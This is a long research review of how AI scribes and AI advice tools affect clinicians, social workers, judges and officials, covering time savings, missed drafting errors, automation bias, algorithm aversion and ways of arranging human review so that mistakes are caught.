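In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to usual care for two months. Doctors given Nabla cut their time writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. The reduction with Microsoft's DAX Copilot was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the averages may understate the time a regular user saves.

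Scores for burnout, workload and exhaustion improved with both scribes, although two of the three results for Nabla were borderline. On a five-point scale, doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". They also reported one mild adverse event.

A second trial gave 66 practitioners a scribe in three randomly assigned waves over 24 weeks. They used it for 38% of their 71,487 notes, according to Consultant360. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports 30 minutes less documentation a day and a clinically meaningful drop in burnout scores. Participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which could bias the burnout surveys more than the logged time.

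Users' estimates of time saved are less reliable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot without a control group, most participants reported saving hours each week, but the record system's logs showed that even the heaviest users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week.

It's much less clear whether patients get more attention, and this wasn't a main outcome in either trial. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study at several centres, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, and clinicians reported giving patients more attention. But in the pilot with the 13.6-minute saving, patients' ratings of how well the clinician listened didn't change significantly.

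Some of the time saved apparently goes to other patients. In a larger observational study, clinicians who used an AI scribe for at least half of their visits fitted in one more visit a week, according to TechTarget. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that scribe users did about as much work outside office hours as non-users.

### Replies that doctors sent uncorrected

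The trials didn't test whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a serious error. One draft misspelt a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

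Twenty doctors reviewed patient portal messages drafted by AI, four of which contained errors. At least 13 of the doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, on average, doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the tool and 75% considered the drafts safe.

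At least 65% of doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent a draft unedited, so many must have edited a draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of checking would count those drafts as properly checked.

The study was small and used fictitious patients. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without the drafts. Automation bias and haste may each explain part of the result.

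In daily use, clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of them. The tool drafted a reply to every message, even though 80% of messages got no response, so staff had unnecessary text to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) cites researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and concluded that correcting a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch.

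### Social work and benefits

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (Research in Practice, 2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 on a computer or paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied AI transcription in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland for its report *Scribe and Prejudice*. It interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there, one of the researchers said in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes, and some could work normal hours for the first time in years.

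Workers' checking varied just as widely. Some spent an hour checking a draft carefully, while others skimmed it in minutes and pasted it into the case system, according to a summary by the social care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). Workers had caught invented suicidal thoughts, mistranscribed dialect, and jokes and mentions of pets in children's files. Parker, who works at the institute, adds in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that a persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to spot than a false statement.

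The tools also changed the tone of what people said. Drafts were more formal and clinical, and less centred on the person, than good social work records. For example, a mother who says "I'm shattered, and he winds me up" might be recorded as "Mother reports exhaustion and difficulty regulating her response to the child". No single word is clearly wrong, but the second version reads like evidence against her. CASCAIDr notes that such language can influence court decisions and whether a family meets the threshold for intervention.

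Some professionals say that an AI scribe misses things they would have noticed and written down themselves. In HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026), the psychotherapist Paul Boyer says that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that his employer's scribe is bad at picking this up. *Beyond human ears* points out that tools that process only sound also miss body language and visible distress.

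People may also lose the thinking they do as they write. A social worker who has to explain in her own words why a child is at risk may discover that she isn't sure. This loss is plausible, but the institute found almost no systematic evidence on how the tools affect professional skills. Some of the workers it interviewed avoid the problem by recording the meeting but writing the report themselves.

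Research on benefits interviews is scarcer, though British public services are adopting similar tools. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists Justice Transcribe and Minute, a government tool for councils. Suppose a woman claiming disability benefit tells an assessor, "I can walk to the shop on a good day, but then I'm in bed for two days." The draft reads "can walk to the shop", and the assessor signs it. An official who has never met her then refuses the claim. That official may be careful and have full authority to approve it, but the file leaves out the two days in bed, which would have changed the decision.

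### The time account

Suppose an AI scribe saves a doctor 6 minutes of writing per note, and checking the draft properly takes 4. The net saving is 2 minutes per note, or 40 minutes over 20 notes. A doctor who signs the notes without reading them saves the full 120 minutes, which makes the tool look three times as useful. If an organisation evaluates a scribe only by time saved, its least careful staff will appear to get the best results. CASCAIDr reports that councils' evaluations overwhelmingly measured efficiency.

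Whether an AI scribe appears to save time can depend on what is measured. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation with primary care providers, the share of the encounter spent on documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% with a scribe. But the whole encounter, including time to review and edit the note, wasn't significantly shorter.

A deployer can estimate how much checking time it takes to catch each faulty note. If 31% of notes contain an error and a 4-minute check always finds it, reviewers spend about 13 minutes for each faulty note they catch (4 ÷ 0.31). If they find only a third of the faulty notes, roughly as Biro's doctors did, that rises to nearly 40 minutes. That much time is easier to justify for catching a false aspirin allergy than a wrong calendar date.

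Reading the riskiest parts of a note closely therefore makes more sense than skimming the whole note. Fox and colleagues suggest checking allergies and medicines, any examination the note describes, the patient's identity if it didn't come from a record, the diagnosis the doctor gave, and plans written up as already done.

Staff also need to be given the 4 minutes for checking. Parker wants employers to protect part of the saved time for this. If a manager fills all 6 minutes saved with extra cases, staff can only keep up by skimming.

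### Choices for the deployer

The best person to check a note is usually someone who was in the room, and the best time is soon after the conversation. Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, requires social workers to edit and take responsibility for every note. Its managers then check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look AI-written. The managers' check should catch generic notes, but a manager who wasn't at the visit is unlikely to notice a false one. Some councils go further and bar AI transcription from statutory assessments, safeguarding and decisions about mental capacity. That seems prudent until they know how well their staff check the notes.

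The reviewer also needs something to check the draft against. If the note says a heart tracing was done when it hasn't been, the reviewer can catch the error by checking the transcript. But if the tool transcribed the wrong drug, the note will match the transcript, and the reviewer can catch the error only from the recording or someone's memory. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the draft contains no suspicious sentence to check.

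Software doesn't yet reliably catch omissions. In tests described by Fox and colleagues, AI checkers were good at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but were close to chance when something was missing. A more elaborate method, which listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note, caught 25% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Reviewers should therefore check whether the draft leaves out anything the person said, preferably by recalling the conversation before reading the draft.

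Deleting the recording when the worker signs the notes protects privacy, which matters to people who have had bad experiences of being recorded by the police. But it also destroys the best evidence of what the person said. For a benefits interview, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the recording, with tightly restricted access, until the deadline for an appeal has passed or any appeal has ended. A claimant who told the interviewer that she can walk to the shop only on good days could then prove that she said so.

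The Ada Lovelace Institute wants AI-generated care records to be clearly identifiable. A labelled record can still be written in natural, personal language, so this is compatible with the Scottish council's wish for notes that don't look AI-written. Readers will learn little from a label on the whole note once most notes have one. Marking individual entries that nobody has confirmed would be more useful. If the emergency nurse saw "aspirin allergy, unconfirmed", she would know to ask the patient.

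Finally, the person described was also in the room, and may be the only one with a strong reason to read every line. Deployers can show people the note while they still remember the conversation and give them a simple way to dispute it. Article 16 of the GDPR already entitles people to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but they first have to know about the error. The correction must also reach every copy. A patient who has a mistaken allergy removed from the clinic's note is still in danger if the hospital copied the note before the correction.

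## How AI advice changes what clinicians and officials decide

Even an accurate record doesn't protect reviewers from bad advice. When an AI tool recommends a diagnosis or a risk level, the reviewer can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. To measure both errors, researchers need to know the correct answer and what the reviewer would have decided without the tool.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

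When the doctor was wrong and the tool was right (171 cases), doctors switched to the tool's answer 64.3% of the time. When the doctor was right and the tool was wrong (48 cases), they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. If they had deferred blindly, the first figure would have been near 100% and the second near zero. These doctors could tell good advice from bad, but not very well. With this mostly accurate tool, they missed more correct answers by rejecting good advice (61 cases) than by accepting bad advice (17 cases).

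The cited sources seem to have mattered a lot. When doctors thought at least one source supported the tool's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. But the doctors judged the support themselves, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources.

### When the advice is wrong

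In the best-known measurement, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 20 doctors training to be radiologists. The doctors read 15 written cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose the next step, such as a biopsy. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong.

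Participants in both experiments saw the advice automatically. Qazi and colleagues made it optional in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with either unmodified ChatGPT-4o advice or advice that contained planted errors in three of the cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

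The table combines these results with the radiologists' scores from Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

| Experiment | Participants | Score with sound advice (%) | Score with wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| | Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |
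| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7 | 89.3 |
| Qazi and colleagues | Doctors with AI training | 84.9 | 73.3 (average of all six cases) |

The drop in the last row looks modest because it averages three cases with errors and three without. After statistical adjustment, the drop was 14 points (confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

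Experience helped in both breast-imaging experiments, but very experienced radiologists still lost 37 points, while advanced residents lost only one. This gap is more likely due to the difference in tasks than to better judgement among the residents. The residents read a written description of the findings, and every wrong risk estimate was at least 33 percentage points from the right one, so a trained reader could see that the number and the text didn't match. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous image has much less to check a wrong suggestion against. Chance may also have played a part, since each group had only ten residents.

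Those experiments tested wrong suggestions, while an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews tested what happens when the tool flags nothing. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

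### When outcomes contradict the advice

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments to test whether doctors stop trusting a tool once their patients' results contradict it. In the first, 105 doctors decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered.

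The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 for both. Yet doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The doctors' general attitude to AI and their view of this AI's reliability made no significant difference to whom they treated.

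In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the drug had no effect. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest.

The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are very close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Doctors may have reported that percentage without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. A doctor in the first experiment who treated 89% of 30 such patients also had only about three untreated patients for comparison. The label therefore limited what doctors could learn about it by influencing whom they treated.

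Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been sensible, since the disease and drug were unfamiliar. The doctors had no patient histories, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. These conditions justify their first few decisions better than their firm belief, after 60 patients, that a useless drug worked.

### What newer tools change

In the 2023 mammography experiment, the researchers chose the errors themselves, so a better model wouldn't have changed the result. Better tools give wrong advice less often, but they don't necessarily make people better at spotting it.

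In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 477 readings (9.1%), pathologists who had been wrong without the AI were right with it. Suppose wrong advice reduced their accuracy by 60 percentage points, as it did for inexperienced radiologists. Across all readings, the loss would be

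0.023 × 60 ≈ 1.4 percentage points

At the mammography experiment's error rate of 30%, the same weakness would lower accuracy by 18 points. When a tool misreads only 2.3% of slides, the total harm from automation bias can be much smaller than the tool's benefit, but a patient whose slide it misreads is no better protected than before.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments with language models suggest that the weakness persists. Qazi's group has since run a trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It tested a remedy and offered every doctor some faulty advice, so it can't show how much the errors worsened their performance. How an AI presents its work may matter too. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that doctors trusted wrong outputs and distrusted right ones with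 both kinds of AI it tested, but did so less with an agent that used tools than with a model that only reasoned.

### Good advice that experts reject

Rejecting good advice from an algorithm is called algorithm aversion. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics' summary of the *JAMA* article by Emanuel and his co-authors. The 227 radiologists who gave too little weight to an accurate chest X-ray tool are one example.

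Sánchez reports on a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with ordinary resources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, and others may have asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure either.

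That result is now dated. In a trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with ordinary resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

People can't easily tell whether AI advice is helping or misleading them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students, 65 of whom became more accurate with AI and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so a student's sense of having learned from it didn't show whether it had helped. In a 2021 pilot with general practitioners, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, wrong AI advice about skin lesions reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points while the doctors' confidence rose by almost 6.

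### Officials and selective adherence

Officials may follow advice that suits them rather than defer to machines in general. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned.

In three Dutch experiments, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how people respond to advice from algorithms and from human experts. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction along with warning signs that it might be wrong. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, regardless of the source.

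The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments therefore comes from the wider public, not officials.

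These experiments show that people treat a machine's advice much like an expert's, not that they resist bad advice. Sánchez cites a similar result for doctors: the same wrong advice reduced their accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human. Replacing the tool with a senior colleague's note might not make a reviewer any more careful.

In criminal justice, risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in judges' decisions, describes a 2019 online experiment by Green and Chen. People who saw risk scores made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. The scores reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but for high-risk defendants they affected the two groups differently. In a separate laboratory study,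 participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

Real judges also depart from scores unevenly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It also cites a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human errors. Judges tended to accept recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly too lenient, but discounted those that were mistakenly too harsh.

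Overriding an accurate prediction is not always a mistake. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores, and used the scores less over time. The tool didn't bring the public safety gains its designers had expected. But a judge who believes that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend can still think that youth is a reason for mercy, and so disagree with the tool's purpose rather than its accuracy.

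Some overrides have little to do with the individual case. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) studied homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis by inferring their usual assignment rule from past data. Caseworkers departed from that rule more often to send people to a programme when it had openings. A manager who counted those overrides as detected errors would be mistaking a response to vacancies for error correction.

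### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence that officials can catch a tool's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has scored reports from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

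After the launch, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool lacked information about some families and displayed wrong scores, though most were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, comparing each displayed score with the one the tool should have shown.

When a score was too low, workers often seemed to recognise serious problems not reflected in it. For reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they ordered investigations in almost 60% of cases where the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated, more than half of those whose scores were too low then received services, compared with 15% of the rest.

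Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They ordered an investigation in 57% of the cases that the tool had marked mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases marked mandatory. They rejected the other 43% of the false alarms, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Some of the 57% may have needed an investigation anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of reports overall.

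The approval rule may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that workers act on their own doubts more readily when the score is too low, because leaving a child in danger is much worse than making an unnecessary visit. The study's "right" score is only what the tool would have calculated with correct data, so a worker who agreed with it could still be wrong about the child.

### A field trial in Colorado

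The Allegheny study shows that workers can correct a tool, but it doesn't show whether having the tool was better than having none. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this with a similar tool in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, child protection teams could see the score for randomly chosen families but not for others. The trial covered 4,681 children and about 170 workers.

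Teams of about five people first heard the allegation read aloud. If the family was in the tool group, one team member could then look up the children's scores. The team discussed the case until everyone agreed on whether to investigate. The tool based its scores mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. Before the trial, workers had practised on examples in which the score alone would be misleading, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a child with no previous record.

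Children in the tool group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more high-scoring families.

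Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of cases but didn't follow it mechanically. Their notes suggest that the score directed their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family with a long history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool alone would have done worse than the teams with the tool, on both safety and fairness. They could only estimate this because the law didn't allow them to test the tool without people.

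### Why some reviewers catch errors

The child protection workers in Allegheny had information independent of the tool. They had the phone call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history when the tool's copy didn't. Access alone isn't enough, because the doctors in Qazi's trial could also use ordinary medical resources, and many still followed the planted errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing workers only the score may even have helped in Allegheny, because they had to look at the original data. A neat summary of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded them not to look further. In a clinical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations didn't stop biased AI advice from reducing doctors' accuracy.

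**Experience** helps most when people gained it without the tool. Allegheny's workers had learned to judge reports before the scores arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well. The advanced residents in the breast-imaging simulation had also completed a dedicated rotation. But experience also makes people more confident in their own judgement, which can lead them to reject more good advice.

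**Time** has weaker direct evidence because none of these studies varied it separately. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. Colorado's teams could disagree with the score during a discussion, and they heard the allegation before seeing the score. That order may matter too, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view.

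**Feedback** helps only if it reveals the error. The doctors in Vinas's experiments saw every outcome immediately, but they would have had to compare treated and untreated patients in both groups to discover that the labels were wrong. The problem is harder for hospital staff. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of patient record systems, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Nurses and doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so none of them was well placed to notice how often the model failed.

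### From the laboratory to practice

AI advice is wrong more often in laboratory studies than in practice. The tools in the mammography and breast-imaging experiments gave bad advice in 30% to 50% of test cases, and no real patient suffered if a doctor followed it. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to the total number of mistakes in a clinic.

Each AI error could have a smaller or larger effect in practice than in these experiments. Frequent errors might put participants on guard, whereas a doctor who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row has good reason to trust the next one. Real consequences should make people more careful, but a waiting room full of patients leaves them less time to check the advice.

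There is still little field evidence from clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that helped refer patients from primary care to specialists. Doctors' notes were much the same whether or not they had used the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also have been similar if doctors had ignored the chatbot. The trial also doesn't show how doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment, and researchers can't ethically introduce dangerous errors into real patients' care to find out.

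A deployer can learn more from these studies by comparing working conditions than by favoring field studies over laboratory ones. The benefits officer who sees only a recommendation and two buttons has real claimants, but she works in much the same conditions as the doctors in Vinas's experiments. If she could also see the payslip, her conditions would be closer to those of Allegheny's hotline workers.

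## Arranging the review so that mistakes are caught

A benefits officer whose screen has two buttons and doesn't show the claimant's payslip would probably catch more mistakes with a better screen. Her agency can decide whether she judges a claim before or after seeing the tool's advice, what explanation comes with the advice, and whether the screen shows how uncertain the advice is. The agency also decides which cases get no advice and when a colleague checks her decision. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but seldom on officials.

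### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, so they have something to compare its advice with. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such methods grew out of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which interrupt quick, habitual thinking in medicine and aviation.

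The best recent evidence for answering first comes from Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at one Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. With misleading advice, trainees who answered first got 53.5% of answers right, against 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. With good advice, they got 65.2% right, against 66.2%. Answering first therefore protected trainees from misleading advice and barely lowered their scores with good advice, although the study was too small to rule out that they made somewhat less use of good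 advice.

Other results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But three forcing methods failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The most effective methods also tend to be the most frustrating. In an office, someone frustrated by having to enter a first answer fifty times a day may start entering answers without thinking.

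If the AI is usually right, seeing its answer first may do no harm. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% with ordinary resources. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about 90%. Among doctors who went first, seeing the AI's view improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

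Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answer can influence the AI, even when the AI is instructed to disregard it. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A deployer that wants two independent opinions should therefore store the tool's answer before giving the tool the reviewer's.

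Besides accuracy, one argument for judging first is that people may prefer it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations said, unprompted, that they preferred the doctor to form a view before getting help from AI.

### The heart-sound trial

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging a case before seeing the tool's advice helps when a good tool malfunctions. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from a tool that had supposedly been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

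Over four blocks of ten sounds, the researchers cut the share of correct recommendations from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the recommendation before answering. The other half classified each sound unaided, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

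Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first didn't help overall, and in the last block the people who had judged first did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. Since there were only two possible answers and the tool was always wrong, their final answers matched the tool's nearly half the time. Yet their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so many participants must have given the right answer and then abandoned it.

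One possible reason is that participants lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the tool, so they may have doubted themselves when they disagreed with it. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the tool had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The gap in the last block is little more than one heart sound per person, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Participants also had no patient to examine, and few tools fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. The mismatched pictures may have confused people instead of alerting them. Even so, a hospital shouldn't count on individual doctors to notice that a tool has broken. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and suppliers are better placed to notice, because they can monitor results across many patients.

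Two standards have been proposed for judging whether human oversight succeeds. One requires the person and the AI together to beat the AI alone, and the other requires them to do at least as well as the unaided person.

The participants scored 81% with a tool that was 90% accurate, so they failed the first standard when the tool was working well. In the other three blocks they beat the tool but did worse than unaided participants, so they failed the second. Either standard can mislead on its own. For example, a score of 58% easily beats a tool that is always wrong. A hospital should apply the first standard to a tool in normal use and the second to a simulated breakdown.

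### What explanation to show

An explanation of an AI's advice could help reviewers spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for advice written by GPT-4, and left its mistakes in. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of the formats or to no AI, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans.

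| What the radiologist saw | AI's diagnosis correct (%) | Gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75 | 5.0 | 25–31 |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65 (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63–80 |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 | 12.2 | 30 |

Only the gain in the bottom row is statistically clear. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.

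The poor result for lists is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the radiologist stops considering others.

The researchers credit step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists recognise errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with lists, since radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong ones about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. Part of the gain may reflect better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason in steps. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

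Written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it's more useful to give the reviewer something to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

Los Angeles courts can grant a debt collector a default judgment if the defendant doesn't respond. Only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond, so court staff have to find errors in the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for these courts that goes through a case one legal requirement at a time. It extracts relevant quotes, confirms that they appear in the file, and only then writes a recommendation based on them. The reviewer can open each quote on its original page.

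In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant judged requirements 5.3 percentage points more accurately and 26% faster than those without it. They caught most of its mistakes, though they still accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. The gains were largest where the facts were scattered over many pages. For example, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed. Both groups worked from the same list of requirements and had up to ten minutes per case, more than double what court staff usually have.

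A quote lets the reviewer confirm what the tool included but is much less useful for finding what it left out. One remedy, called evaluative AI, is for the tool to set out the evidence for and against several answers instead of defending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this approach on people choosing which law applied to illegal online content. When the AI made an error, people who used evaluative AI were right 28 percentage points more often than people who got a conventional explanation.

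### Warning about doubtful advice

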